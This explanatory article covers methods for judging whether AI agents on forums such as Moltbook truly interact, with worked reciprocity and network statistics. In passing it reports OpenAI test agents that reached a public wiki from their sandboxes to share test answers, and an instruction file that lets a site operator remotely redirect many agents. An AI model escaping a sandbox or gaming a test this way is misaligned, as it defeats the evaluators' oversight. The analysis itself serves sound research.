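# Telling real interaction from parallel output in populations of AI agents

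## What counts as interaction, and where AI agents meet

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT) that runs in a loop with tools, memory or a schedule, so it can act without a prompt for each step. Since 2023, developers have opened social media sites where these agents post and comment on each other's posts while humans mostly watch. The best known is Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 and had more than a million registered accounts within weeks. It looks like any other large forum, with communities, threads, votes and famous posts.

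Agents on such a site do not necessarily affect one another. A post with fifty comments may have started a conversation, or it may have drawn fifty separate replies from agents that read the post but none of the other comments. The number of comments doesn't show which happened. The difference matters to anyone who treats the behaviour of a population of agents as evidence of what such populations can do. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity, which drew media attention around the world. Ning Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that humans drove most of those stories.

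In Moltbook's first days, Scott Alexander placed the site somewhere between "AIs imitating a social network" and "AIs actually having a social network" in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. In a follow-up, *Moltbook*, he asked about causes and effects rather than whether the agents are conscious or care about what they write. This approach is useful because researchers can look for causes and effects.

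### Umbrellas, monologues and a test

The sociologist Max Weber drew a similar distinction about a century ago in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. He counted an action as social only if the person acting takes account of what others do and is guided by it. If everyone on a street opens an umbrella when a shower starts, each person is reacting to the rain, not to the others. Weber adds that the press can influence large numbers of scattered people at once. AI agents can be influenced in the same way by a model that many of them share, an instruction file they all fetch, or the post at the top of everyone's feed. Each of these is a common cause, which acts on many agents at once and makes them alike without any contact between them.

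Weber's own criterion requires more than influence. In his view, two cyclists who collide have not acted socially, though their attempts to avoid each other are social action, and so are any insults that follow. When someone learns a handy procedure by watching a neighbour, the neighbour's action causes the learner's, but Weber does not call the learner's action social because the learner is attending to the procedure and not to the neighbour. This criterion is hard to apply to agents because it depends on the meaning an actor attaches to an action, which nobody can determine from a log of posts. Weber himself conceded that observers often cannot tell mere influence from meaningful orientation. The criterion would also exclude an agent that picks up a procedure from another agent's post, which is exactly the sort of event that researchers studying agent populations want to detect. A workable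 notion of interaction for agents drops the demand for meaning but still excludes separate responses to a shared cause, such as people opening umbrellas when it rains.

The umbrella example does not cover what the psychologist Jean Piaget called "collective monologue". For *The Language and Thought of the Child* (1923), he and his co-workers wrote down what two six-year-old boys said over about a month of mornings at a school in Geneva, and they classed part of it this way. In collective monologue, a child talks aloud in front of other children about what he is doing, without expecting them to pay attention or understand. Their presence prompts him to talk, but what they say does not affect what he says.

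Agents interact when what one does depends on what another did. Parallel output is text that agents produce in the same place without any of it depending on what the others wrote. The counterfactual test for telling them apart is whether an agent's output would have differed if the other agents had been absent or different.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent with the same input will rarely write the same comment twice, and one changed comment proves nothing. The comparison has to be between probabilities. Let Y be what an agent posts, and let x and x′ be two different sets of messages that the others might have written before it. Hold the agent's model, its instructions and everything else fixed. The agent's output depends on what the others wrote if, for some x and x′,

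P(Y | do(x)) ≠ P(Y | do(x′)).

The "do", a notation from causal inference, means that someone set the messages rather than just observing them. This matters because agents that happened to read x may already have differed from agents that happened to read x′. For example, agents whose owners set them up to talk about philosophy will read and write philosophy in philosophy communities, but they would have written it even without reading any there.

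Removing the other agents altogether is also a comparison, but it is a less precise test than changing what they wrote. An agent instructed to comment on the top post cannot comment if nobody has posted, so its output depends on the presence of others. But if it would write the same two lines of praise under any post, then, as with Piaget's talking child, its output depends only on others being present, not on what they say.

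Researchers can't run either comparison in full on a public forum, because only one history took place, so they need a substitute for the missing half. Some run experiments in which they switch off contact between agents. Those who work with data from a live site mostly use a null model, a version of the data constructed so that the effect they are looking for is absent. For example, they may shuffle which comments appear under which posts. A measurement of interaction is very hard to interpret without such a comparison.

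### Steps of evidence

Evidence that agents affect one another comes in several grades, which run from the slightest involvement to the deepest:

1. Contact. Something that another agent wrote is part of what the agent reads.
2. Reply. The agent answers it.
3. Uptake. The answer uses the particular content of the message, and would not fit equally well under a different one.
4. Lasting change. The agent behaves differently later, outside the exchange, because of what it read.
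5. Shared norms. The members of a group keep to some regularity of behaviour, expect it of one another and enforce it.
6. Joint coordination. Several agents fit their actions together, so that the outcome depends on the combination.

The order reflects how much the agents would influence one another's behaviour, not how certain we can be that they did. Something that looks like a norm can arise by accident more easily than genuine uptake can. A thousand copies of one model may greet newcomers in the same way without ever having interacted, but a reply that takes up an odd detail from an unusual post is hard to explain unless the agent read the post.

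An agent doesn't have to go through every step. It can make a lasting change in its behavior without replying to anyone, for example by saving a tip to a file and using it for months. It can also take up another agent's argument in a new post in a different community, which a count of replies will miss. When agents upvote a post, it rises in the feed and more agents read it, so the whole group's attention shifts without any agent addressing another. Interaction requires some contact between agents, but a vote total can be enough.

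Agents can even coordinate without any contact. Two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main railway station, each reasoning that the other will think of it. Copies of one model are presumably better at this than any two humans, since they reason in much the same way. By the test above, copies that coordinate like this have not interacted, but their actions still fit together, and someone worried about what the group might do may not care how that happened. So agents may be coordinating even when their threads are shallow, and we can't conclude from coordinated behaviour alone that they had a conversation.

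### Three working definitions

Three studies of Moltbook set out what they would accept as social behaviour before they measured it, and they chose differently.

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) asks whether activity on Moltbook is "meaningfully social" or "largely an as-if performance". He judges this by what he calls interactional signatures: reciprocity and repeated exchange between the same agents, sustained conversation below the top level of a thread, and persistence beyond one-off replies to highly visible posts. He also describes two patterns that can imitate these signatures: many agents reacting to the same popular post without engaging one another, and heavy posting that gets almost no replies. He does not count network-wide features, such as short chains of acquaintance between any two members, as evidence of social interaction, because many nonsocial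 systems have them too.

This approach is attractive because anyone with a public log can compute the signatures, but they describe only the outward form of an exchange. Two agents told to answer every reply could trade compliments for a hundred turns and score very well, while an agent that learns by reading but never replies would score zero. Holtz leaves open whether low scores mean a hollow imitation of human talk or a kind of sociality that takes other forms, and that caution seems right given his evidence.

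Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, look for change in the agents themselves. They define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behavior that is "induced by sustained interaction" in an AI-only society and goes beyond what the agent's own topic drift or outside events would explain. The word "induced" makes this a causal claim, and ruling out drift and outside events requires a comparison with what the agent would have written anyway. Of the three definitions, this is the closest to the counterfactual test, though it is narrower because it excludes some interactions, such as a single exchange in which one agent corrects another and both then forget it.

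Li and colleagues then divide the idea into three dimensions: whether the content of posts across the society grows more alike, whether individual agents adapt to feedback and to those they deal with, and whether influence and consensus settle into a stable pattern. Only the adaptation of individual agents follows directly from the definition. Posts can grow more alike through a common cause, such as many owners switching to the same new model in the same week. And agents that influence one another strongly may move apart, as people do in a quarrel. Li and colleagues expect convergence because they assume that agent societies work like human ones, which one can reasonably doubt.

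The third approach contrasts form with function. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) take the form from danah boyd and Nicole Ellison's standard definition of a social network site: members have profiles, lists of connections, and the means to browse both. Moltbook has all of these. Function is what such features do for people on human platforms. To look for it, Zerhoudi and colleagues check whether posts draw real answers, exchanges run both ways, votes track quality and replies argue with what came before. They also check whether agents post on the subjects in their profiles, communities stay on topic and links lead to outside knowledge.

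This definition is the broadest of the three, and some of what it counts is not interaction. Votes could track quality even if every agent judged alone, as long as all of them had the same model's taste. Conversely, agents that swap working code in a poetry community would fail the topic criterion even though they plainly affect one another. Comparing agents with humans also assumes that a society of agents, if there is one, will use a forum as people do. Unlike the other two definitions, this study's framework treats the platform's instruction files as a separate layer of analysis, so it includes a common cause from the start.

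Activity on the same forum can count as interaction under one definition but not another. Suppose one agent posts a better way of keeping notes, a thousand others read it and adopt it, and nobody replies. None of Holtz's signatures would appear. Li and colleagues would count the change if this kind of contact were sustained. Most of the functions that Zerhoudi and colleagues list would be missing. Under the counterfactual test, each adoption is a clear case of interaction.

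### Moltbook

Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts or other comments, and vote up or down. Votes feed a score that can determine a post's place in the feed, and they count toward the author's running total, called karma. Agents can also subscribe to submolts and follow one another. They do all this through an API, a set of commands that lets one program operate another, rather than by clicking as people do on Reddit. Humans come to the site to read.

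Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active in the background on its owner's computer, connects to the owner's messaging services and carries out tasks. As Zerhoudi and colleagues explain, an OpenClaw agent gains new abilities from "skills", which are text files of instructions, and has a "heartbeat", a scheduled routine that wakes it to work through a list of recurring tasks. Moltbook comes as a skill, with commands for registering, reading and posting, and instructions to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat list. At each heartbeat, the agent then fetches a second file from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step. It checks the feed, may comment or post, and goes back to waiting.

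The check-in interval has changed. On 30 January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a version that told agents to check in every four hours or more, while Zerhoudi and colleagues reproduce one that sets the interval at thirty minutes. The arrangement itself alarmed Willison, because whoever controls the website can send new instructions to every agent that checks in. It also matters for the study of interaction, because agents on Moltbook take their routine from a common source, and edits to that source have at times changed what much of the population did. The source also contains encouragements such as "be the friend who shows up". If many agents begin doing the same thing on the same day, the heartbeat file is the first place to look.

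Each agent has a human owner, and how much the owner does varies. Registration takes a single API command, and a human then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. Some owners presumably let their agent post about whatever it likes, some give it a subject, and some give it the exact text. Astral Codex Ten describes this range and argues that humans can't have written everything, because there are too many comments and they appear too quickly. Accounts also can't be counted as independent voices, because one person can own many of them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and found that the site had no way to check whether an agent acted on its own. A single agent can also have more than one account. One of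 the most popular early posts came from an agent that had registered a second account after forgetting its first.

Lasting change may be impossible if agents forget between sessions, and the studies disagree about whether they do. Li and colleagues say Moltbook's agents have memory, and list this among the features that distinguish the site from earlier agent societies. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents keep no persistent memory between sessions. The heartbeat instructions have the agent record when it last checked the site, so it must be able to store at least that. What it stores about other agents probably depends on how its owner has set it up, so any single answer is likely to be wrong for many accounts.

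Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and took its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, into its AI research division, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). The site was still running in October, but with far fewer active agents than at its peak. De Marzo and colleagues count about 124,000 in the busiest week of the launch and less than a tenth of that by autumn. About 10,000 new posts still appeared each day by then, but only a few dozen new agents joined.

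### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, an older site, resembles X. It opened in April 2023 and passed 45,000 accounts within months, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) describes how a human writes a short description of a character and the platform then runs the agent, which at each turn picks from a menu of actions such as posting, searching, liking, replying or following. Owners therefore have less room to interfere than on Moltbook. But the agents have a stronger common cause, because the platform supplies the model and the surrounding instructions for all of them. The model was ChatGPT in 2023, and mainly Claude 3.7 in the period that *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) covers.

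### The Moltbook datasets

Most of the field evidence on agent interaction comes from a few Moltbook datasets that researchers collected through the site's API. The three below differ greatly in length.

| Collection | Dates in 2026 | Agents | Posts | Comments | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 that posted or commented | 13,875 | 115,031 | At most 1,000 comments per post; no list of who follows whom |
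| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January – 9 March | 120,811 that posted | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 | Only some of the nested comments, except in 7,243 busy threads that the team crawled again |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January – 6 October | 184,909 that posted or commented | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | Some comments missing from very large threads; analysis of thread structure omits posts with 100 or more comments |

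There are also smaller collections. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention earlier studies of 39,026 and 19,802 posts, and *MoltNet* (2026) cites several public archives, including the Moltbook Observatory Archive.

The agent counts are far below the totals Moltbook advertised because most accounts never wrote anything. De Marzo and colleagues report that about 12% of 1.5 million registered accounts were active. Li and colleagues' population figure of roughly 2.6 million is also a count of registrations.

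Some of the gaps bias results in a known direction. Agents answer each other in nested comments, so a crawl that misses some of these will make threads look flatter and exchanges more one-sided than they were. The cut-off at 100 comments in the data of De Marzo and colleagues removes only 0.49% of posts, but those posts hold about 62% of all comments, so their account of thread structure largely leaves out the biggest discussions. A more basic gap is that all three collections record what agents wrote but not what each agent had read beforehand, so researchers have to infer contact, the first of the steps.

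The two shorter collections record agents running on models from early 2026 or before. The longest also begins with such agents but continues into October. Judging by a rough comparison of post counts, about two thirds of its posts date from after 9 March, by which time owners could have moved their agents to newer models. A low score from the first weeks is evidence about those agents under those instructions, and it would be rash to apply it to later models on the same forum.

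## Reply networks: overall shape and reciprocity

A public log records whom an agent answered, but not what it read. Researchers use these answers to build a reply network, a graph with agents as nodes and an arrow from each agent to every agent it has answered. Suppose A writes a post, B and C comment on it, and A answers B's comment. The arrows are then B→A, C→A and A→B. If B comments on ten more of A's posts, there is still only one arrow from B to A, though some researchers would give it a weight of eleven. Researchers usually leave out agents' replies to their own content, which made up 8% of replies on Moltbook according to *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026).

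Researchers also differ in which arrows they draw. Holtz draws one from each commenter to the author of the post or comment it answered, as do Hou and Ji (2026) in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected only comments made directly on posts, so their version of the example would omit A's answer to B and show only two agents commenting on a third agent's post.

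### What a popular feed can produce by itself

In the eight months of Moltbook data that De Marzo and colleagues collected, most posts drew few comments and a few drew thousands. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the number of posts with a given comment count falls roughly as that count to the power −2.22, so posts with 1,000 comments are about 170 times rarer than posts with 100. On Reddit the exponent is between −1.7 and −1.9, which makes huge discussions somewhat less rare. New comments on a Moltbook post tail off with its age much as activity on Twitter does. Posts with ten times the comments have about ten times the upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times the upvotes on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for this difference, including downvotes and the standing of the author, and rejected them all.

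They take the similarities as a sign that agents may show complex emergent behaviour like that of human groups. But this kind of inequality, which statisticians call a heavy tail, can arise in many ways. If one owner runs an agent every minute and another tries it once, their activity will be very unequal even if neither agent has read anything the other wrote. Spam also makes the number of comments per post unequal. De Marzo and colleagues had to remove 33,578 posts, 0.8% of the total, on which a few accounts or a few repeated texts supplied most of the comments. Those posts held about half of all the comments in the stored data.

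A heavy tail can arise even if agents have no preference for popular pages. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied an episode from June 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered a small public wiki. The agents could edit it from inside their sandboxes (closed-off test environments) and used it to pass each other answers. The wiki had no index, only a list of the latest edits. In the paper's model, an agent that wants a new page to write on creates one 26% of the time and otherwise picks a line at random from the last 100 on that list. It ignores what the page is about and how many agents have used it. But each edit puts a page back at the top of the list, which makes the next agent more likely to pick it. As a result, 2.8% of pages in the model gather at least 20 agents and 0.5% at least 40, compared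 with 3.1% and 0.7% on the real wiki.

The wiki agents affected one another, since every edit changed what the next agent saw. But a platform that used its own rules to put some posts at the top of everyone's feed would produce a similar tail, even if no agent read another's comments.

Short paths and clustering look more like signs of a society. In Holtz's network, two agents are on average 2.91 steps apart, ignoring the direction of replies. Mean local clustering, the average chance that two of an agent's contacts are in contact with each other, is 0.470. Network scientists call a network with both features a small world. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found the same combination in a slightly later snapshot, with an average distance of 2.39 steps and clustering of 0.542. They suggest that the interactions "have developed emergent social dynamics" like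 those of human communities. Holtz warns against this inference, and it is easy to construct a case in which it fails.

A reply network can be strongly small-world by the usual measures, short paths and high clustering, even if it consists entirely of one-way comments on two popular posts. Suppose agents P and Q write the two posts at the top of the feed, and P comments once on Q's post. A thousand other agents comment on both posts without reading the other comments. Any two of the thousand are two steps apart, through P or Q. Each has two contacts, P and Q, who are also in contact with each other, so each agent's local clustering is 1 and the average over the whole network is 0.998.

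Global clustering can show whether a few hubs are inflating the local figure. It is the share of connected triples, each made up of an agent and two of its contacts, that close into triangles. In the invented network it is 0.003, because almost every triple has P or Q in the middle and two commenters on either side who have never dealt with each other. Holtz's global figure is 0.043, less than a tenth of his local one, as one would expect if much of the local clustering came from agents commenting on the same few popular authors. Li, Ma and colleagues also report clustering 670 times that of an equivalent random graph. That factor is consistent with a random graph in which every pair of agents has the same chance of a link. Such a graph has no hubs, so the comparison cannot rule out hubs as the cause of the clustering.

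Communities can appear without any replies. Price and colleagues built a second network that joins two agents whenever both have posted in the same submolt, whether or not either has seen the other's post. They kept the strongest tenth of the links and found 79 communities with a modularity of 0.65. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share expected by chance given how many links each agent has. The network of actual comments had less distinct communities, with a modularity of only 0.30. One tight cluster among the best-connected agents consisted of 14 accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano. Either homophily, the tendency of agents that are already alike to end up in the same place, or a single owner with several accounts would be enough to explain such a cluster.

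### Human networks and rewired networks

Hou and Ji compared Moltbook's reply network from the morning of 2 February with published figures for human networks. The Moltbook network had 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed links, so the average agent had replied to about nine others. On a plot of links against members, it sits close to the line that the human networks form. Hou and Ji infer that similar constraints on communication govern both, but one point near a line is weak evidence for that. The human figures also come from varied sources, including studies of social networks, an online game and Wikipedia.

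The internal structure differs more from that of human networks. A tenth of the agents received almost half of the incoming links. Agents with many links were linked mostly to agents with few, whereas well-connected people in human social networks tend, if anything, to be linked to each other. Clustering was higher than in nearly all of the human networks.

Some of this might follow simply from how many links each agent has. To find out, Hou and Ji used a null model that keeps those numbers and scrambles everything else. One picks two arrows at random, say A→B and C→D, and swaps their targets, which gives A→D and C→B. Every agent still answers as many others as before, and as many others still answer it, but whom it answers is now a matter of chance. After a great many swaps one measures the scrambled network, and then repeats the whole procedure to get a range of values. The result is usually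 a z-score:

z = (observed value − mean of the rewired networks) / standard deviation of the rewired networks.

The largest connected piece contained about the same share of agents in the real and rewired networks, so the link counts are enough to explain why Moltbook is connected. Clustering and modularity were both well above the rewired values, and the communities were more equal in size than in the rewired networks.

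Hou and Ji then sorted triads, sets of three agents, by which arrows run between them. Triads with no arrows were more common than in the rewired networks, and nearly every other kind was rarer, including chains, triangles and triads with a two-way link. In human networks, people often get to know the friends of their friends, which closes triangles, so Hou and Ji took the shortage as a sign that Moltbook follows different principles.

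This result is hard to reconcile with the high clustering. Rewiring hardly changes the number of triples that could close into triangles, so a network with more clustering than the null model should also have more triangles. The mismatch likely arises because Hou and Ji counted triads in a random sample of 5,000 agents but measured clustering on the whole network. In a network that depends on a few hubs, a sample can easily miss the agents that belong to most of the triangles. The shortage of connected triads is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the count on the full network.

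The excess of clustering and modularity is probably real, but it does not establish interaction either. Rewiring can join agents that would hardly ever have had the chance to answer each other, such as one active only on 28 January and one that arrived on 2 February, or a poetry account and one that only visits a trading submolt. Price and colleagues found a median of two and a half minutes between an account's first and last observed action, so the need to be active at the same time must severely limit which pairs could interact. Agents that see the same feed in the same hour will form clusters that rewiring destroys, even if each agent responds only to the posts. A fairer null model would swap arrows only between comments from the same submolt and hour.

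### Reciprocity, worked through

A popular feed is much worse at producing answers that go in both directions. The standard measure of these is reciprocity, the share of arrows that have a partner pointing the other way:

r = L↔ / L,

where L is the number of arrows and L↔ is the number that have such a partner. In the example with A, B and C, two of the three arrows do, so r is 0.67.

Holtz's network has 70,145 arrows. If one ignores direction, it has 63,246 links. Each mutual pair counts twice in the first number and once in the second, so there are 70,145 − 63,246 = 6,899 mutual pairs. They account for 13,798 arrows, and

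r = 13,798 / 70,145 = 0.197.

Holtz reports this figure, describing it as about a 20% chance that, if one agent has replied to another, the other has ever replied back. The share of pairs in contact where both agents have replied to each other is 6,899 / 63,246, or 10.9%. Both measures are valid, but they differ by almost a factor of two. If the first is r, the second is always r / (2 − r).

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 18,855 of 1,151,825 directed pairs are reciprocal and give a reciprocity of 3.3%, but that fraction is 1.6%. The 3.3% is correct only if 18,855 is the number of mutual pairs, each containing two directed pairs, so their formula is the same as Holtz's. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.1% of 148,273 "unique interaction pairs" were reciprocal, which could be a share of directed pairs or of unordered pairs. If it is a share of unordered pairs, Holtz's formula would give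 7.9%.

| Study | Dates in 2026 | Agents | Arrows | Reported reciprocity | Share of pairs that are mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 5,981 | 70,145 | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | to 4 February | 22,021 | 209,504 | 12.9% | 6.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January – 5 February | 27,269 in the dataset | 148,273 (arrows or pairs) | 4.1% | 2.1% or 4.1% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January – 8 February | 14,067 | about 109,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
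| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January – 9 March | about 120,000 in the dataset | 1,151,825 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

### Why the figures run from 1% to 20%

Most of the differences in the table probably have more mundane causes than agents answering each other in the first few days and then losing interest.

The lowest figure is low largely because of how mutual pairs are defined. Price and colleagues' data include only top-level comments, so two agents count as a mutual pair only if each has commented on a post by the other. An author's replies to comments under its own post don't count. Both agents must therefore have written posts and comments, and only 26.7% of the accounts in the data had done both. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) restricts the measure differently, by computing the share of mutual pairs separately within each thread. Two agents that answer each other in different threads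 don't count, but an author and a commenter it replies to do. Figures from the two methods are not comparable with each other or with Holtz's.

Missing comments also lower the measured reciprocity. Suppose a crawl catches a random fraction f of all arrows. It catches both halves of a mutual pair with probability f², so the measured reciprocity is f × r, where r is the true value. Missing half the arrows therefore halves the measured reciprocity. The gaps in Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl are in the nested comments, which probably lowers reciprocity more than random losses would, so their 3.3% is more likely too low than too high.

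The gap between the figures from Li, Ma and colleagues (12.9%) and Zhang and colleagues (4.1%) may come from these two sources alone. Their data cover nearly the same days, so neither the age of the site nor the length of the window can explain it. But the dataset of Zhang and colleagues has about a third fewer comments, and a random loss of that size would lower 12.9% to about 8.6%. If their 4.1% is a share of pairs, the comparable figure is 7.9%. This is a guess about their definition, but it brings the two results close together.

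A longer window raises reciprocity because agents have more time to reply. Price and colleagues found a typical daily value of around half a percent, against 1.0% over the full twelve days. Growth lowers reciprocity, because each newcomer that leaves one comment and never returns adds an arrow that is unlikely to be returned. Moltbook had an enormous number of such visitors in February. A few very busy accounts also lower reciprocity. The busiest agent in Li, Ma and colleagues' network is at one end of 16,879 of the 209,504 arrows, about 8% of the total. If an account like that comments on everything, the reciprocity of the whole network falls without any change in how the other agents behave.

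To find out whether agents answered each other less over time, one would have to split a single complete crawl into windows of equal length and track the same agents across them. Comparing the 19.7% from the site's first days with the 3.3% from the whole period up to 9 March cannot settle the question.

### How much reciprocity chance would give

Some arrows will find partners by accident, and the more arrows there are among a given number of agents, the more often it will happen. Garlaschelli and Loffredo, in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, therefore subtract what chance would give. Let N be the number of agents and ā the density of the network, which is the share of all possible arrows that exist:

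ā = L / (N(N − 1)).

If arrows fell at random, the probability that any given arrow had a partner would simply be ā. The corrected reciprocity is

ρ = (r − ā) / (1 − ā).

This measure of reciprocity is 1 if every arrow has a partner pointing the other way, 0 if partners are as common as expected by chance, and negative if they are rarer. Food webs, for example, have negative values.

For Holtz's network, ā is 70,145 / (5,981 × 5,980), or 0.00196. Then ρ = (0.1967 − 0.0020) / (1 − 0.0020) = 0.195. The correction is small because the network is so sparse. If the arrows were placed at random, about 0.2% would be reciprocated. The observed figure is 19.7%, about 100 times as high, so comments in Moltbook's first days were not distributed among agents at random.

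This correction wrongly treats all agents as equally active. Holtz describes a few "super-repliers" that wrote a disproportionate share of the replies, while the median agent had replied to just one other. An agent that comments on thousands of others and also writes popular posts will end up in many mutual pairs without meaning to answer anyone back. The rewiring model from the last comparison accounts for this because it preserves each agent's number of outgoing and incoming arrows.

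One can estimate what it would give. In a rewired network, the chance of an arrow from i to j is about (arrows out of i × arrows into j) / L. Multiply this by the chance of the opposite arrow, add up over all pairs and divide by L, and the expected reciprocity comes to

r₀ ≈ (Σ kᵢⁱⁿ kᵢᵒᵘᵗ)² / L³,

where kᵢⁱⁿ and kᵢᵒᵘᵗ are the numbers of arrows into and out of agent i. If agents that answer many others are no more likely than the rest to receive many answers, this reduces to the density, 0.2% in Holtz's case. If the two go together, so that the sum is c times as large, r₀ grows by a factor of c². With c at 3, chance would give Holtz's network a reciprocity of about 2%. With c at 10 it would give 19.6%, and there would be nothing left to explain. (The approximation fails for very large hubs, which is why researchers rewire the network on a computer instead.)

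There is evidence that c is well above 1. The most influential agent in Li, Ma and colleagues' network, eudaemon_0, had received answers from 1,244 agents and answered 2,368. The product of those two counts is 2.9 million, more than the 2.0 million that the products for all agents would add up to if the counts were unrelated. But across all agents, the two counts are only weakly correlated (0.21). In Price and colleagues' network, none of the twenty agents that rank highest for commenting on others is among the twenty that rank highest for attracting comments. To explain the 12.9% in Li, Ma and colleagues' data, c would have to be about 17, which seems too high. Most of the excess reciprocity would probably remain after rewiring, and anyone with the data could measure how much in an afternoon.

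Even reciprocity above that level can be misleading. P may comment on Q's post on Monday because it is at the top of the feed, and Q may comment on P's post on Thursday for the same reason. The formula doesn't account for order or content, so it counts these two comments as a mutual exchange.

### Which humans to compare with

Almost every study that reports reciprocity on Moltbook calls it low, by comparison with people. The comparisons are less solid than they look.

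Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with "22–60% on human platforms". The 22% is the share of follower relationships on Twitter that go both ways. Following someone takes one click and lasts until one of the two cancels it. A reply is a single event, and it becomes reciprocal only if the other side writes back during the study period. Two people can follow each other without exchanging replies, or the reverse. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of reciprocity to be similar, so the Twitter figure should be left out of the comparison.

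The upper part of the range is more relevant, since it refers to interaction on Reddit, where Zerhoudi and colleagues put reciprocity at 30–60%. But they don't say whether the figure counts arrows or pairs, whether it applies within threads or across the whole site, or how many days it covers. On Moltbook, reciprocity can be 1% or 20% depending on choices like these. Holtz's benchmark of 30–70% is for "some human online social networks", which again may not be reply networks.

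For human messages, Garlaschelli and Loffredo report a ρ of 0.194 in a network of e-mails sent at a university. Holtz's Moltbook network has a ρ of 0.195. The match is weak evidence, because e-mail differs from a forum in many ways and the two networks differ in size and duration. Still, people choose whom to e-mail and often expect an answer, yet the e-mail network is no more reciprocal than Moltbook was in its first days. It is therefore hard to argue that a reciprocity of 20% is in itself unlike anything humans do. The main evidence that Moltbook is less reciprocal than a human forum is the later and larger collection of Zerhoudi and colleagues. Their figure of 3.3% is so far below the Reddit range that missing comments are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

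Answering this question requires applying the same formula to a human forum of similar size over a similar number of days. Eziz does this for the depth and persistence of threads, using the same methods to analyse Reddit data from the same period. He also points out that observational data can't separate the effects of the agents' habits from those of the platform. If Moltbook's ranking pushes a reply out of view before the agent it addresses next checks in, that agent will not answer, however inclined it is to reply. Humans on the same site might reciprocate no more often.

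### Social in some other way

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* that comparing agents with humans is "not very useful" because agents have different motivations and communication styles. They propose studying agent networks on their own terms instead. Holtz is open to a similar view.

The objection has some merit. People answer each other partly to keep up relationships, and an agent that doesn't remember earlier exchanges has no relationship to keep up. An agent can also influence others without getting a reply, as happened on the wiki that OpenAI's agents discovered. A typical agent was active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards. When it wrote down a question and its answer, the agents that benefited often arrived after it had gone, so they couldn't write back to it. A network of who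 helped whom on that wiki would look much like a scientific citation network, in which new papers cite old ones but not the reverse. The wiki network's reciprocity would be close to zero, even though the agents were plainly helping each other pass the test.

So low reciprocity does not show that agents have no effect on each other, but that doesn't make comparisons unnecessary. Ting and colleagues set the human benchmark aside and then describe Moltbook as a place of "collaborative problem solving". Their own numbers give little support to this. The density and average number of links they report imply a network of roughly 380 agents. It falls into 366 strongly connected components, groups within which one can get from any agent to any other by following the arrows. Two agents that have answered each other always belong to the same component, so with this many components, no more than a few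 dozen agents can have had a two-way exchange. The sample is only 3,050 posts and may have missed some answers. But within it the great majority of agents never got an answer back from anyone they had answered, and this holds whether or not humans are the right standard.

The counterfactual test applies to any form of agent sociality. The wiki comes closer to allowing that test than Moltbook does, because its log recorded both what each agent wrote and what it could have seen beforehand. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia could check whether agents went to the pages that were visible at that moment or to the ones that had attracted the most agents so far. Among pages with similar numbers of previous visitors, a page with ten lines in the list of recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract the next agent as a page with one. Among about equally visible pages, it made little difference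 whether a few agents or fifty had already written there.

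## Thread depth, timing and returning to a conversation

Threads record where and when agents replied to each other, which a reply network leaves out. Every comment on Moltbook replies to either the post or another comment, so the discussion under a post forms a tree.

The depth of a comment is the number of reply steps between it and the post:

depth(post) = 0, depth(comment) = depth(the message it answers) + 1.

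A direct comment on the post has depth 1, and a reply to that comment has depth 2. Holtz and Eziz count this way, but *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, gives direct comments depth 0. The deepest comment in that study, at depth 4, would have depth 5 by Holtz's count, the same as Holtz's deepest. All the depths below count a direct comment as 1.

Branching is the average number of direct replies that messages at a given depth receive. In Eziz's data, a post with at least one comment gets an average of 5.57 direct comments. Those comments get 0.153 replies each on average, and those replies get 0.008 each. The average thread therefore has 5.57 × (1 + 0.153 + 0.153 × 0.008) = 6.43 comments, and 87% of them reply directly to the post.

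Other measures depend on who wrote the comments. Author return is whether the post's author comments in the thread. Re-entry is the share of comments by agents that had already commented in the thread. Turn alternation is the share of comments at depth 2 or more in which an agent replies to someone who was replying to it, so the authors along the chain run A, B, A.

### Three threads with ten comments

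Suppose agent P writes three posts, and each gets ten comments. Under the first, ten different agents each comment once. Under the second, agent Q and P take turns replying to each other, starting with Q. Under the third, P replies to itself ten times in a row.

| Measure | Ten direct comments | P and Q in turn | P alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean depth | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
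| Comments that get a reply | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
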